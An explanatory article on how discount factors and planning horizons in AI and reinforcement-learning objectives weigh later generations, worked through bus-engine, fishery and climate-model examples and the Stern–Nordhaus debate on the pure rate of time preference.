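# Discount factors and planning horizons in AI objectives, and what they imply about later generations

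## What are a discount factor and a planning horizon?

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), that sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one in an AI system's objective. A planning horizon is how far ahead outcomes count in that objective. Both terms are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and in the older mathematics of planning on which it is based.

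Engineers usually pick γ for technical reasons, but economists and moral philosophers have long used the same arithmetic to weigh the welfare of people not yet born. Economists use a pure rate of time preference, δ (delta), the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. An AI system that helps run a forest, a power grid or a pension fund affects people far in the future, and its objective gives them some weight even if nobody thought about them when setting γ. When does that setting amount to a judgement about how much later people matter, and would anyone defend that judgement? Designers who would rather lengthen the horizon or drop discounting altogether also have to ask whether the resulting objective is mathematically well defined and safe.

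### The discounted return

Reinforcement learning treats a problem as a sequence of steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to the next state, often partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each possible action.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand, simplified from economist John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. Each period, a maintenance manager either keeps or replaces an engine, which has low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine has high mileage the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and provides a low-mileage engine for the next period.

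To compare two policies the manager needs one number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + … = Σ γᵗ·rₜ₊₁, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The next reward, r₁, counts in full. The one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on without end. When outcomes depend on chance, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

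With γ = 0.9, the best policy in Rawat's example keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one. Replacing a worn engine gives up 0.7 now, 0.5 for the replacement and 0.2 in lost output, in return for better periods later, so whether it is worthwhile depends on γ. With the same engine, costs and odds, solving the equations for other values of γ gives a break-even point of about 0.61, below which the best policy is to run the worn engine forever. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler example, a fork in the road where the better branch changes as γ passes 0.5.

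A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward's weight halves with every 69 steps of delay, because 0.99^69 is almost exactly 0.5. After 138 steps, about a quarter of the weight is left, and after 1,000 steps, about 0.00004 of it.

People often summarize a discount factor by its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … sum to exactly 100, so a system that earns 1 at every step forever has the same discounted return as one that earns 1 for 100 undiscounted steps and then nothing. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) proves the matching result for investment, where the discounted shortfall against the best strategy equals 1/(1−γ) periods of the undiscounted shortfall.

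| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Steps for a weight to halve | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.90 |

The effective horizon is a rough guide, because rewards beyond it still carry weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps hold only about 63% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 1%, the horizon for γ = 0.99 is 459 steps. Both definitions count steps, so the length of time they cover depends on how often the system acts. A hundred steps is less than two minutes for a controller that acts every second and a century for a planner that acts once a year.

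### Episodes and fixed ends

The other way to bound the future is to stop counting rewards at some point. Engineers call a bounded stretch of activity an episode, such as a game of chess, one attempt at a task, or a simulated year. They can set γ = 1 within the episode, so that every reward counts equally, and give everything after it ends a weight of zero. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes the traditional approach as using γ below 1 for activity that goes on indefinitely and γ = 1 for episodes. A designer can also combine the two by discounting rewards within an episode.

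A discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards, but never to zero. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away outweighs one today if it is more than about 23,000 times as large. With a fixed planning horizon, rewards after the horizon don't affect which policy is best, however large they are.

A fixed end also makes the best action depend on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the right choice only in the last seconds. In the bus engine example, suppose the manager's accounts close after a set number of periods, with γ = 1. In the final period the manager should keep a worn engine, since earning 0.2 is better than paying 0.5. With two periods left, the manager should replace it, because paying 0.5 and then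 earning 1 leaves 0.5, while running the old engine twice earns 0.4. The sum leaves out whoever inherits the worn engine after the accounts close. Under a constant γ with no end date, a single rule based only on the engine's mileage is best in every period.

### The other "time horizon"

Reports on AI progress use a similar phrase, "time horizon", for something else. METR, an organisation that measures what frontier AI models can do, publishes a time horizon for each model it tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times and finds the task length at which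 the curve crosses 50%.

The result measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work on its own. That misreading comes first in a list of common ones that one of the method's main authors wrote and METR (2026) published. The result is the amount of human labour that the model can replace half the time, and models that succeed usually finish much faster than a person would. The estimates are also imprecise. The same list gives Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected its calculations, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

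The length of the tasks an AI can complete and the planning horizon of its objective do not determine each other. A program that schedules engine replacements with γ = 0.999 gives weight to rewards a thousand steps away but cannot write code. A developer could also train a language model on coding tasks that take a person two days, with a reward when the tests pass and none afterwards. METR might measure a long time horizon for that model, even though its training objective ended with each task.

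A trained system also shows a time preference when someone asks it to choose between a smaller benefit soon and a larger one later. This preference is separate from the γ used in its training, and the two need not match.

### Why engineers discount

The oldest reason for discounting is to keep the sums finite. Without it, a policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step forever both have infinite total reward, so their totals can't be used to rank them. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. More generally, if no single reward exceeds some limit, the return cannot exceed that limit multiplied by 1/(1−γ). Ranking policies by their long-run average reward per step also avoids the infinity, but it introduces other difficulties.

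Discounting also makes the calculation converge. Most methods estimate the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state onwards, by repeatedly updating a guess. Each update sets the value of a state to the reward of the best action plus γ times the current guess for the next state. For the bus engine with γ = 0.9, a starting guess of zero for both states becomes 1 and 0.2 after one round and 1.54 and 0.40 after two, and further rounds approach the true values of 5.34 and 4.31. Such an update is called a contraction because every round cuts the largest remaining error to at most γ times what it was. Rawat credits the general proof to the statistician David Blackwell in 1965. This is also why a patient objective, with γ closer to 1, takes more computing. The error is guaranteed to fall a hundredfold within 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, but only within 459 rounds at γ = 0.99. At γ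 = 1 there is no such guarantee, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the basic procedure may then fail to converge.

Noise is another reason to choose a lower γ. A learning system has to estimate returns from sample runs, and rewards far in the future are noisier because they depend on more chance events. A lower γ gives these rewards less weight, but it also introduces bias, because the system then estimates a more short-sighted quantity than the one the engineer had in mind. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) describe in *Decoupling Time and Risk* how the variance of the learning updates grows sharply as γ approaches 1, making training unstable and slow. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with a range of γ values on a problem where long-run average reward was the proper measure of success. Higher values slowed learning, and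 lower values produced worse policies. An engineer can therefore choose γ to balance learning speed against accuracy without considering how much later outcomes matter.

The remaining reason to discount is that the process may stop before a reward arrives. Suppose that at every step it has a fixed chance of 1−γ of stopping for good. A reward t steps away then arrives only if the process survives that long, which has probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, the chance of stopping, or hazard rate, is 1% per step. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of someone shutting down a robot, an engine failing and an organism dying. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical work on ideal learning agents, likewise calls constant-rate discounting appropriate if γ is the probability of surviving each cycle. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally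 Biased Learning*, reads a factor of 0.95 as a mean lifetime of 19 periods, one fewer than the 20 given by 1/(1−γ), because he counts from zero.

This reading of γ holds only if the hazard is constant and does not depend on what the system does. The second condition fails for a robot that can drive itself off a ledge, and Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single γ may misdescribe such cases.

They also distinguish inherent from artificial discounting. Discounting is inherent when it is part of the problem itself, with γ representing an interest rate, a real chance of termination or somebody's actual impatience. It is artificial when it is part of the method for solving the problem, used to keep sums finite, help with convergence or reduce noise. A designer who uses discounting still has to choose a horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls the apparent escape from this choice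 an illusion, because γ brings an effective horizon with it and, for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one.

Rawat writes that economists have mostly treated the discount factor as a primitive of preferences, a fact about how willing a person is to trade consumption now for consumption later. They study departures from it as departures in behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it is often a tuning parameter that the user chooses. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) had already described recent practice this way. Pitis objects that although a fixed discount had worked well for games and other tasks with clear goals, nobody had shown that it suits general use, for instance as a model of human preferences.

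For a system that takes one step a year, an engineer's discount factor γ converts directly to an economist's discount rate δ, since γ = 1/(1+δ). A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a δ of about 1%, and a γ of 0.999 to about 0.1%. (When economists discount money instead of welfare, they add a term for rising incomes, following the Ramsey rule.) An engineer might raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999 because a new algorithm had made training stable enough, but an economist who proposed the same change for public policy would have to justify it to people who think later generations already get too much weight, or too little.

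## When does a discount factor decide how much later people count?

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 in a chess program changes how it plays. The same change in a program that recommends carbon taxes could move costs between people alive now and people born in the next century. The arithmetic is the same in both programs, so the difference must come from what the rewards represent, who receives them and how far into the future they are summed.

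Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write out the moral version of the formula. They start from consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and express it as an instruction to choose the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ · v(sₜ₊₁) ], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here E is the expected value, and v(s) is the value of the world's state s. In the utilitarian version of the theory, v(s) is the total well-being of everyone who exists in that state. Replacing v with reward gives the discounted return of reinforcement learning. Card and Smith say reasonable people might disagree about how good each outcome is, how likely it is, and how large γ should be.

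The γ in an AI system's objective is a weight on later people when the objective really has this form, which requires four conditions:

- The reward measures welfare, or something that tracks welfare closely.
- Later people's welfare enters the reward, as well as that of the system's owner or its present users.
- The objective runs into later people's lifetimes, with no end date before they are born and with enough weight left to affect a decision.
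- The system really optimises the objective, so that its actions follow from the weights in it.

### A chess program, a warehouse and a forest

A chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss meets almost none of the conditions under which discounting decides how much later people count. Its reward doesn't include anyone's welfare, and the game is over within hours. If the discount factor γ is below 1, it only gives the program some reason to prefer a quick win to a slow one.

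A warehouse scheduler might make one decision a minute, with a reward for each order shipped on time and a penalty for overtime. At γ = 0.999, its effective horizon is about 17 hours, and γ affects whether it clears small orders now or keeps a loading dock free for a lorry due in the afternoon. Overtime affects workers' welfare, but the workers are the same throughout. The discount factor therefore determines how much a worker's evening counts relative to the same worker's morning, not how much one generation counts relative to another.

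A program that manages a forest, with one step per year, can meet all four conditions. Suppose its designers reward it each year for the benefit that people get from timber, clean water and walks, whoever those people are, and set no end date. If the program finds something close to the best plan, then γ = 0.99 gives a person who walks in the forest a hundred years from now about 37% of the weight of a person who walks there today. This is true even if the designers used 0.99 because it was their software's default.

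With small changes to the same program, γ no longer decides how much later people count. If the reward is the present owner's profit, γ reflects the owner's impatience, and the objective doesn't include later people. If the accounts close after twenty years, people alive after that get a weight of zero whatever γ is, even though the program would still be felling trees that they might have used.

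A system can therefore fail the conditions and still greatly affect later people. Card and Smith make a similar point about fairness tests for automated lending, many of which compare approval rates or error rates across groups of applicants. These tests cover only the people who apply, and only the immediate result of each decision, which Card and Smith call equivalent to a discount factor of 0. That discount factor follows from what the test designers decided to measure, though they never chose it explicitly. A loan can transform a family's prospects or ruin them years later, but the tests measure neither effect.

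The welfare condition is hard to check. As Rawat points out, engineers write the reward function down, whereas economists have to estimate utility from the choices people make, so the two do not correspond exactly. The code shows what a system is rewarded for, but finding out whether more reward makes people's lives better requires evidence about those people.

Choosing whose welfare to count comes before choosing γ. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that people can disagree about which past, present and future generations, and which other forms of life, a measure of social welfare should include. He also admits that economists choose their welfare functions partly for convenience. His own "pragmatic" functions combine guesses about society's values, studies of what people want, and a preference for equations he can solve. Economists can therefore choose a discount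 rate partly for tractability too, though they usually have to defend it in print.

A learning system may end up with a policy that is far from the best one for its objective without anyone noticing. The system's time preference also need not match the γ used in training. A conventional climate-economy model is easier to judge, because a numerical solver finds the plan that maximises an explicit welfare function, to within a known tolerance.

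Dobrev (2019), in *Event-Driven Models*, argues that γ does not belong in an agent's goal, which is a high average score over its whole life. Discounting from the start of a life would make its beginning much more important than its end, which he finds senseless. He separates what an agent wants from how it tries to get it. Someone who longs for a holiday in Honolulu but goes somewhere nearer, because Honolulu is too far, still wants Honolulu. On his view, discounting is a sensible strategy for an agent that is unsure about the future, and the agent should raise γ as it becomes more confident.

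Dobrev's distinction suggests a test for designers. Suppose a new algorithm could train the system equally well at any γ. Designers who would then raise γ towards 1 had been using the lower value as a strategy, while those who would leave it unchanged had a preference about time. For a given γ, though, the system behaves the same whatever the designers' reason for choosing it. If a harvesting program fells a whole forest because its γ is 0.97, later people have no forest in either case.

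### Converting γ to a yearly rate

If each step lasts Δ years, a year contains 1/Δ steps, and the weight of a reward shrinks by a factor of γ^(1/Δ) for each year of delay. A constant yearly rate δ shrinks it by e^(−δ). Setting the two equal gives

δ = −ln γ / Δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. With yearly steps this agrees closely with the once-a-year formula γ = 1/(1+δ): for γ = 0.99, the two give 1.005% and 1.010%.

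With daily steps, the same γ of 0.99 gives a reward one year away a weight of 2.6%, and δ is about 367% a year. With monthly steps, δ is about 12% a year, and a reward a century away has a weight of about six millionths. A modeller who refines a forest model from yearly to monthly steps without adjusting γ therefore gives almost no weight to rewards a century away. The correct adjustment is to take the twelfth root of γ, which turns 0.99 into about 0.9992.

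| δ per year | Weight after 100 years | People in 100 years whose equal gains balance one person's gain today | γ with yearly steps | γ with daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.9990 | 0.9999973 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 1.6 | 0.9950 | 0.9999863 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.7 | 0.9900 | 0.9999726 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 4.5 | 0.9851 | 0.9999589 |

The rates in the table span much of the range economists debate, from close to zero up to the 1.5% that William Nordhaus used for climate policy. In the column for daily steps, every γ except the 1 in the top row is above 0.9999. Engineers rarely set γ that high because it adds noise and computing time. Matching 0.1% a year with daily steps makes the effective horizon 365,000 steps, and standard value updates would then need up to about 1.7 million rounds to cut their error a hundredfold.

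Longer time steps reduce the computation needed to plan with a low discount rate. If a planner acts once every five years, a discount rate of 0.1% a year needs a γ of only 0.995, and the same guarantee takes about 920 rounds. The plan is cruder, though, because the planner cannot react to anything that happens between steps. The length of the time step can therefore affect whether a designer chooses a horizon that reaches later generations.

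### Welfare or money

The yearly rate from this conversion corresponds to the pure rate of time preference, δ, if the reward is welfare, and to the consumption discount rate, r, if the reward is money or goods. The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, relates the two rates. The term ηg accounts for later people being richer and so benefiting less from each additional euro.

Suppose consumption grows at g = 2% a year and η = 1, which means that doubling someone's income halves the value of one more euro to them. After 100 years people are about 7.4 times as rich, so an extra euro does them 1/7.4 as much good. Suppose also that the designer wants δ = 0.1%.

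The designer can give a euro in 100 years the same weight in two ways. One is to reward the system in euros and discount at r = 2.1%, which gives that euro a weight of about 12%. The other is to reward the system for welfare, using a function in which an extra euro adds less the richer people are, and to discount at 0.1%. The euro's weight is then 90% for its date times 1/7.4 for the recipient's wealth, which is again about 12%.

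If the designer rewards welfare but discounts it at 2.1%, growth counts twice. The welfare function already gives less weight to benefits to the rich, and the discount rate reduces that weight again, so the later euro ends up with a weight of 1.7%. The welfare of the later people gets a weight of 12% instead of the 90% the designer intended.

If an AI system is rewarded in euros and discounts them at 0.1% a year, its objective ignores economic growth. A euro for people a century from now who are 7.4 times as rich then gets 90% of the weight of a euro today, so the system will favour plans that require people now to give up too much for their wealthier descendants. If the economy were shrinking, it would favour plans that require them to give up too little.

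Discounting welfare is easy to confuse with discounting output because some climate-economy models maximise welfare and others maximise output. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its learning agents with RICE50+, an established 57-region model. RICE50+ maximises a social welfare function, but the study compares RICE50+'s net economic output with the agents' own objectives. A discount factor of 0.99 on output would mean something different from a discount factor of 0.99 on welfare.

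### How much of a fishery to keep

Fisheries and forests show directly how a discount rate affects later people, because each generation starts with the stock the previous one left. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark worked out how a planner who maximises discounted harvests should manage a renewable resource. He was concerned about private owners who discount steeply and run the resource down.

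Take a fish stock x in a sea that can hold at most K tonnes. Each year it grows by

F(x) = 0.03 · x · (1 − x/K)

A small fish stock grows at almost 3% a year. Growth slows as the stock gets larger and stops at K, a pattern biologists call logistic growth. Assume that catching fish costs nothing and that each tonne is worth the same whenever someone catches it.

The planner has to decide whether to leave one more tonne in the sea for another year. If it does, it can catch that tonne next year, along with whatever growth the tonne added. That growth is the slope of F, which is 0.03 · (1 − 2x/K) per tonne. Waiting pays as long as the slope is larger than the discount rate. The planner therefore fishes the stock down, or lets it recover, to the level where the two are equal:

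x/K = (1 − δ/0.03) / 2

Here δ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts its harvests. The reward is a quantity of fish, so δ equals the pure rate of time preference only if each tonne always adds the same welfare, for instance because people are not getting richer.

| Yearly discount rate | γ with yearly steps | Stock kept, as a share of K | Yearly catch, as a share of the largest sustainable catch |
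|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.9990 | 48% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.9950 | 42% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.9900 | 33% | 89% |
| 1.5% | 0.9851 | 25% | 75% |
| 3% or more | 0.9704 or less | 0 | 0 |

At low discount rates, the discounting planner behaves almost exactly like one that seeks the largest sustainable catch. At 1.5%, it keeps half as many fish. The people fishing during the drawdown share a one-off catch of K/4, and everyone afterwards catches a quarter less each year than they could have. The accumulated losses take about 133 years to exceed the one-off gain, and at 1.5% most of those losses lie too far ahead to change the decision.

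At a discount rate of 3%, the planner catches every fish. The stock grows by no more than 3% a year even when few fish are left, so no tonne is ever worth leaving. With yearly steps, this happens at any γ of about 0.97 or below. With monthly steps, the threshold is about 0.9975, so an agent with a γ of 0.99 would fish the stock to extinction if it optimised its objective well.

Suppose a designer rewards the value of the catch and wants to give later people nearly full weight, with a pure rate of 0.1%. If incomes grow at 2% and η = 1, the correct rate for goods under the Ramsey rule is 2.1%, and the formula then keeps only 15% of the maximum stock. This result depends on the price of fish never changing. The price would probably rise as fish became scarcer and people became richer, which would be a reason to leave more fish in the sea.

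In reality, fishing also gets more expensive as the stock thins out, because boats have to search longer. Fishing can therefore stop being worthwhile before the stock is gone, even at high discount rates. A designer can get a similar effect by adding a reward for the living stock itself. The zero in the table depends on the assumption that harvesting costs nothing, but the direction of the effect holds more widely. Other things equal, a lower γ leaves a smaller stock.

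### Learning systems that manage the climate

Several groups have trained reinforcement learning agents on integrated assessment models, which couple a simplified economy to a simplified climate. None of these agents sets real policy, so they can affect later people only if someone acts on their advice.

In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues gave one agent control of the world economy in two small models. Depending on the model, the agent could tax carbon, subsidise renewable energy, slow economic growth or protect nature. It had to keep atmospheric carbon below a maximum and economic output or consumption above a minimum.

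The group avoided a welfare function because two well-known climate-economy models give widely different results, mainly because of their discount rates, and there is no agreed theory for choosing the rate. A goal of staying within limits seemed easier to justify. They still needed a γ to train the agent, and they used 0.96 in both models they trained it on, listing it in an appendix table of training settings. They had tried various settings one at a time, without a systematic search, to see which made learning succeed. They gave no ethical reason for 0.96 and reported no results for other values.

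If a step in these models is one year, 0.96 corresponds to a discount rate of 4.1% a year and gives a reward a century away 1.7% of the weight of an immediate one. That would be an extreme judgement about later people, and in Clark's fishery it would mean extinction, but the number probably did not work as such a judgement here. In one version of the reward, the agent received 1 for every step inside the limits and 0 otherwise, so taxes and slower growth did not reduce its reward. Staying inside for ever is then better than leaving after 100 steps at any γ above 0, because leaving brings no early gain to offset the later loss. A discount factor can change which option is better only when one gives more reward early and the other gives more later.

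The same reward also fails the welfare condition. The agent sometimes steered the first model to a future in which renewable energy and output grow without limit. At other times it steered the model to a fossil-fuelled economy just above the minimum output, from which it could never reach the better future. Both futures earn 1 per step, so no choice of γ could make the agent prefer one over the other, though people would surely care which one they lived in. With the group's other reward, the distance from the limits, the agent reached the renewable-energy future after enough training.

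The second model gives some evidence that optimisation also affects how far ahead an agent acts. γ was 0.96 throughout training, but the agent's behaviour changed. Early on, it often did nothing in years 20 to 60, which kept the world inside the limits for a while but broke the carbon ceiling after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more episodes. With still more training its success rate fell again, possibly because its stored experience contained too little from the crucial first years. Judging the agent's concern for the next century from its discount factor would have missed this shift from short-sighted to far-sighted conduct and partly back. A follow-up, *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), tested more algorithms and other reward functions.

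RICE-N comes much closer to the four conditions. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022) built it in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* by adding trade, tariffs and negotiations to Nordhaus's regional climate-economy model. The public version has 27 fictitious regions, each with its own agent that sets savings rates and emissions cuts every five years over a simulated century. A region's reward is its population multiplied by the utility of consumption per person. Before any discounting, this weights each generation by its size. One region's population eventually grows to three and a half times its starting size, so its people at that point count, as a group, three and a half times as much as its initial population.

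Since this reward measures welfare, γ in RICE-N corresponds to δ. It is a narrow measure, because climate damage affects it only through lost output and capital. Each region's population path is fixed in advance, so warming does not change how many people live. Each agent's reward also covers only its own region's people, present and future.

Zhang and colleagues gave every region the same discount factor, γ. They noted that real governments often change theirs with a new administration, and followed Nordhaus in adopting a common value "in the absence of any consensus". The common value is a modelling convenience, and they disclaim any judgement about which outcomes are preferable. This is reasonable for a simulation of self-interested negotiators, where γ stands for the negotiators' own impatience. But anyone who took the agents' policies as advice on what governments ought to do would be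 treating the same γ as a judgement about how much later people count.

The paper's experiments compare agents with and without a simple negotiation protocol while keeping the discount factor fixed, and global temperature rises less with negotiation. The discussion proposes different discount factors for different regions as a possible extension. It also proposes replacing the hundred-year span with an election cycle, which would make the agents' incentives more realistic but leave almost all the people whom warming will affect out of the reward.

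Even the century-long span leaves out the benefits of emissions cuts made near its end. In RICE-N's equations, cutting emissions in one step lowers the amount of carbon in the next step and the temperature in the step after that. A region that cuts emissions in the last ten years therefore pays the cost but never receives the benefit, so its own reward gives it no reason to make those cuts.

A later model in the same line shows the effect of step length. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) divides each year into three steps, in which agents propose agreements, accept or reject them, and then choose climate policies. The agents receive a reward only at the third step, and they train with γ = 0.999. If the discount applies at every step, the yearly rate is 0.3% and a reward a century away keeps 74% of its weight, compared with 0.1% and 90% if each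 year were a single step. Modeling negotiation in separate stages, a choice made for reasons unrelated to later generations, would then have tripled the rate.

Economists who build such models treat the discount factor differently. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to Nordhaus's global model and finds the best plan by maximising discounted utility weighted by population, without reinforcement learning. It calls the discount rate one of the most debated parameters in climate policy and checks its results against three alternatives, including the average rate that philosophers suggest and the 1.5% from the 2016 version of Nordhaus's model. It describes such rates as normative stances. Reinforcement learning studies could run the same check by retraining the agents at several values of γ, chosen to match yearly rates that people are willing to defend.

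## What do economists and philosophers say about discounting later people's welfare?

Economists defending a discount rate usually start from the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out the reasoning behind it in a 1928 paper on how much of its income a nation should save. Most of the moral argument is about δ, the rate at which welfare itself is discounted, although ηg, the allowance for rising incomes, is often larger.

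### Where the Ramsey rule comes from

Suppose a society invests one euro this year instead of consuming it, at a yearly return of r, so that people can consume 1 + r extra euros next year. Whether this makes the society better off depends on how much less a euro counts next year. Welfare a year away has a weight of 1/(1+δ). People will also be richer by the growth rate g, so one more euro will do them only 1/(1+g)^η times as much good. The exponent η is the elasticity of marginal utility, roughly the percentage by which the value of one more euro falls when consumption rises by 1%.

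If the return more than makes up for both losses, the society should save more, and if it falls short, the society should save less. The best plan is the one where they balance:

1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

For rates of a few per cent, multiplying this out gives very nearly r = δ + ηg.

Suppose someone's consumption grows by 1.5%, from €40,000 this year to €40,600 next year. With η = 1.25, one more euro next year does 98.2% as much good as one more euro this year. A δ of 0.5% lowers that to 97.7%. The person therefore needs about €1.024 next year to make up for losing €1 now, which is a discount rate of 2.39%. The shortcut gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 = 2.375%. If consumption shrank by 1.5% a year instead, the same δ and η would give a rate of about −1.4%, and a euro next year would count for more than a euro now.

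Some economists choose δ and η on ethical grounds and use the rule to calculate r, an approach they call prescriptive. Others observe r in financial markets and choose values of δ and η that reproduce it, which they call descriptive. The best-known dispute about discounting was largely between these two approaches.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the cost of climate change

In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the UK government. He recommended immediate deep cuts in emissions, at a cost of around 1% of world output a year. William Nordhaus, whose DICE model is the standard small model of the climate and the economy, recommended modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. Stern's discount rate was about 1.4% and Nordhaus's about 5.5%.

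| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of €1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | €249,000 |
| Stern's figures with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | €63,000 |
| Nordhaus's figures with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | €18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | €4,700 |

Stern would pay 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. Their discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points, and 1.4 of those points, about a third, come from δ, the rate at which they discount welfare just because it comes later. Swapping δ alone changes the value of the damage roughly fourfold. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from g, the growth rate of consumption, and η, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

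In his 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus put Stern's δ and η into his DICE model, and the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. He then kept Stern's δ of 0.1% but raised η to 3, which brought the model's return on capital back in line with the market. The model's recommendations returned almost exactly to his original ones. A planner can therefore weigh later people's welfare almost equally and still spend little on them, if it expects them to be much richer and strongly prefers helping the poor.

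Stern's small δ reflected only the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model matched the returns investors earn. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, attribute the gap between their discount rates largely to disagreement about whether justice or market interest rates should set the rate.

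### The case for δ = 0

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist who founded welfare economics, attributed it to a defect in how people perceive the future. In 1948, the British economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity". All three thought that a person's suffering or happiness matters equally whenever they are born.

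The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same point with a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it. It does not seem to matter morally whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. Nobody proposes to count injuries for less the farther away they happen, and Parfit saw no more reason to count them for less the later they happen. He also calculated that at a steady discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. A lower rate only delays this result. At 1.5%, one death now outweighs a billion deaths after about 1,400 years.

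In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Someone who discounted at a constant positive rate in Cleopatra's time would have accepted that trade.

Cowen and Parfit's main argument is that the reasons people give for discounting, such as uncertainty, economic growth and family ties, each correlate only roughly with time. Distant events are often less certain, for instance, but some are nearly sure to happen, such as the continued radioactivity of nuclear waste. They concluded that a planner should count the uncertainity itself and not use the date as a stand-in for it.

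John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, distinguishes between commodities and well-being. An umbrella next year can be worth less than one today, for example because people will be richer or because resources invested today could produce two umbrellas by then. It does not follow that a person's well-being next year is worth less. Broome accepts that market interest rates can be good evidence of how much future commodities are worth today, and he defends impartiality between dates only for well-being. In the Ramsey rule, this means that the discount rate on well-being, δ, is zero, while the rate on commodities, r, stays above zero as long as growth continues.

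### Arguments for a positive δ

**Extinction.** If humanity may die out before a benefit arrives, the planner should multiply the benefit by the probability that someone will be there to receive it. In a survey by Nesje and colleagues, this was the most common reason for a non-zero δ among both economists and philosophers. Most defenders of δ = 0 accept this adjustment because it treats later welfare as less likely but no less important.

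The extinction argument supports only a small δ. If δ is read as a yearly chance of extinction, 0.1% means a chance of about 10% over a century, 0.5% means 39%, and Nordhaus's 1.5% means 78%. One of the surveyed economists suggested 0.2%, or about 18% a century. A fixed δ also leaves out the benefit of a project that lowers the chance of extinction, as a programme to prevent pandemics might. One philosopher in the survey thought that planners should ideally model such risks explicitly, but that including them in the discount rate was reasonable for something as complicated as climate policy.

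One argument for discounting later people's welfare is based on people's actual preferences. People put off saving and dieting, and they charge interest even when there is no risk. If a government should respect its citizens' preferences about housing and transport, it seems arbitrary to overrule their preferences about time. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1963 that a democratic government answers only to its current citizens. One surveyed economist favoured "some deference to individuals' own preference parameters" on similar grounds.

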